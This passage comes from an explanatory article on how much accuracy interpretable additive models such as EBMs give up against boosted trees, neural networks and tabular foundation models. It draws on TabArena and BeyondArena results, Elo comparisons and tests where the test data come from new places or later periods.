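Estimates of the accuracy loss also depend on how readable the model has to be. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) points out that interpretability is hard to define and even harder to quantify. An additive model with 65 heat maps and one with three curves both count as readable in most comparisons, but the one with three curves will usually lose more accuracy.

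### Readable models on broad benchmarks

Papers that introduce a readable model often test it on only a few datasets, which may happen to suit it. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a broader benchmark that researchers keep up to date. According to *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026), it covers 51 datasets, with a median of 6,497 rows and 17 inputs. The benchmark tests most methods with default settings, with tuned settings, and as an ensemble that averages several tuned versions.

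The strongest entries are now *tabular foundation models*, large networks already trained on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. Such a model takes a new dataset's labelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels without further training.

TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a method with a 400-point lead should win on about 91 percent of datasets. Elo reflects how often a method wins but not by how much, so the benchmark also reports how much lower the best method's error is, as a percentage averaged over the datasets.

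The table shows selected results from the 99 entries in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The last column is calculated from the Elo ratings.

| Method | Elo | Best method's error is lower by | Expected wins against the ensembled EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model), default | 1957 | 4.4% | 98% |
| RealMLP (neural network), ensembled | 1476 | 15.1% | 78% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), ensembled | 1400 | 16.7% | 70% |
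| CatBoost, default | 1361 | 17.6% | 65% |
| EBM (additive), ensembled | 1254 | 20.6% | – |
| EBM, tuned | 1220 | 21.2% | 45% |

The EBM is usually less accurate than the stronger methods, but often only slightly. Judging from the averages, its error was roughly 7 percent higher than RealMLP's and 20 percent higher than Kumo-Tabular's. If error means the distance from a perfect AUC of 1, an EBM with an AUC of 0.900 would compare with about 0.907 for RealMLP and 0.917 for Kumo-Tabular.

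These results count against one of Rudin's stronger claims, that complicated networks have made no real progress on many noisy problems because they can't. Foundation models now beat additive models on nearly all of the benchmark's datasets, although the leaderboard does not show how noisy each one is. Perhaps training on many other tables teaches foundation models which patterns are plausible, so they can avoid fitting noise without a rule that forbids interactions. That would reduce the advantage of additive models on small datasets.

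The accuracy cost varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found almost no gap on a large health survey. The EBM scored 0.8430, while CatBoost, XGBoost, a neural network and a foundation model called TabICL scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440.

Linear models show the same unevenness on BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets. Cheng and colleagues report that on its 98 classification datasets, ensembled linear models had an average rank of 29.4 out of 41, slightly worse than ensembled random forests at 28.9. But the linear models had a better harmonic mean rank, which gives extra weight to high placings, at 16.6 against 22.0 for the random forests, so they must have placed near the top on some datasets and near the bottom on many others. On the 44 regression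 datasets, where the task is to predict a number, the three versions of the linear model took the last three places.

Billa and colleagues also found a clear ranking of readable methods on regression datasets but not on classification datasets. They gave each method up to 50 tuning trials per setting, so poor defaults are unlikely to explain the difference. A yes-or-no label carries less information than a numeric one, so complicated patterns may be harder to learn from the same number of rows.

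Additive models also do better if they include the right interactions. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) used a foundation model to choose four interactions for each EBM. On regression datasets from the collection that Billa and colleagues used, these EBMs beat XGBoost. Their average rank was between 2.26 and 2.37, depending on the measure, compared with 1.63 for the foundation model TabPFN. But on TabArena, XGBoost is ahead of the EBM. The two comparisons differ in their datasets, tuning and choice of interactions, any of which could explain the reversal.

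### How the baseline changes the verdict

Additivity can seem to have no effect on accuracy when an additive model is compared with an untuned network. RealMLP with default settings has an Elo of 1220 on TabArena, the same as the tuned EBM. Tuning and ensembling raise RealMLP to 1476, at which point it should beat the tuned EBM on about 81 percent of datasets. But in the original TabArena results, the ensembled RealMLP needed about 6,565 seconds of training per 1,000 rows, nearly a thousand times as long as CatBoost with default settings.

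The best available baseline also improves over time. The best method's error was on average 6.4 percent lower than the ensembled RealMLP's in 2025, and 15.1 percent lower by late 2026. New foundation models probably account for most of this change, although other details of the benchmark may have changed too. The measured accuracy loss from using an additive model can therefore grow even if the model's own accuracy has not fallen.

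P-NET beat a dense network with the same number of weights, but a dense network with that few weights has to be narrow. The comparison shows that P-NET is accurate for its number of weights, but it doesn't show that P-NET would beat the best dense network. Sparse transformers also compare well with dense ones with the same number of weights if their zero weights are not counted.

Sparse transformers do very poorly in comparisons at equal compute, but additive models can do well. In the cardiovascular study, the EBM needed 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. The two were about equally accurate, so the EBM was the better choice for anyone who had to make these predictions repeatedly.

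The measured accuracy cost can depend on whether the test data differ from the training data. All of TabArena's tests use randomly chosen rows from the same data as the training set. A model can therefore gain accuracy from a shortcut that would fail on different data, and a constraint that blocks the shortcut will lower the model's test score.

*Beyond IID* (2026), which introduced BeyondArena, includes harder tests. In 18 of its datasets, the test rows come from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital, and in another 21 they come from a later period. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that tuned and ensembled neural networks beat its foundation model on both kinds of test, even though foundation models lead on random splits. Dataset size explains part of this difference, because many of the datasets with later test periods are also very large. On datasets with at most 100,000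 rows, the foundation model matched the best of the other methods.

The 41 entries that Cheng and colleagues list for BeyondArena include linear models but no other additive models, such as EBMs. The benchmark therefore does not yet show whether the accuracy gap between EBMs and the best models narrows or widens when the test data come from a new place or a later time.
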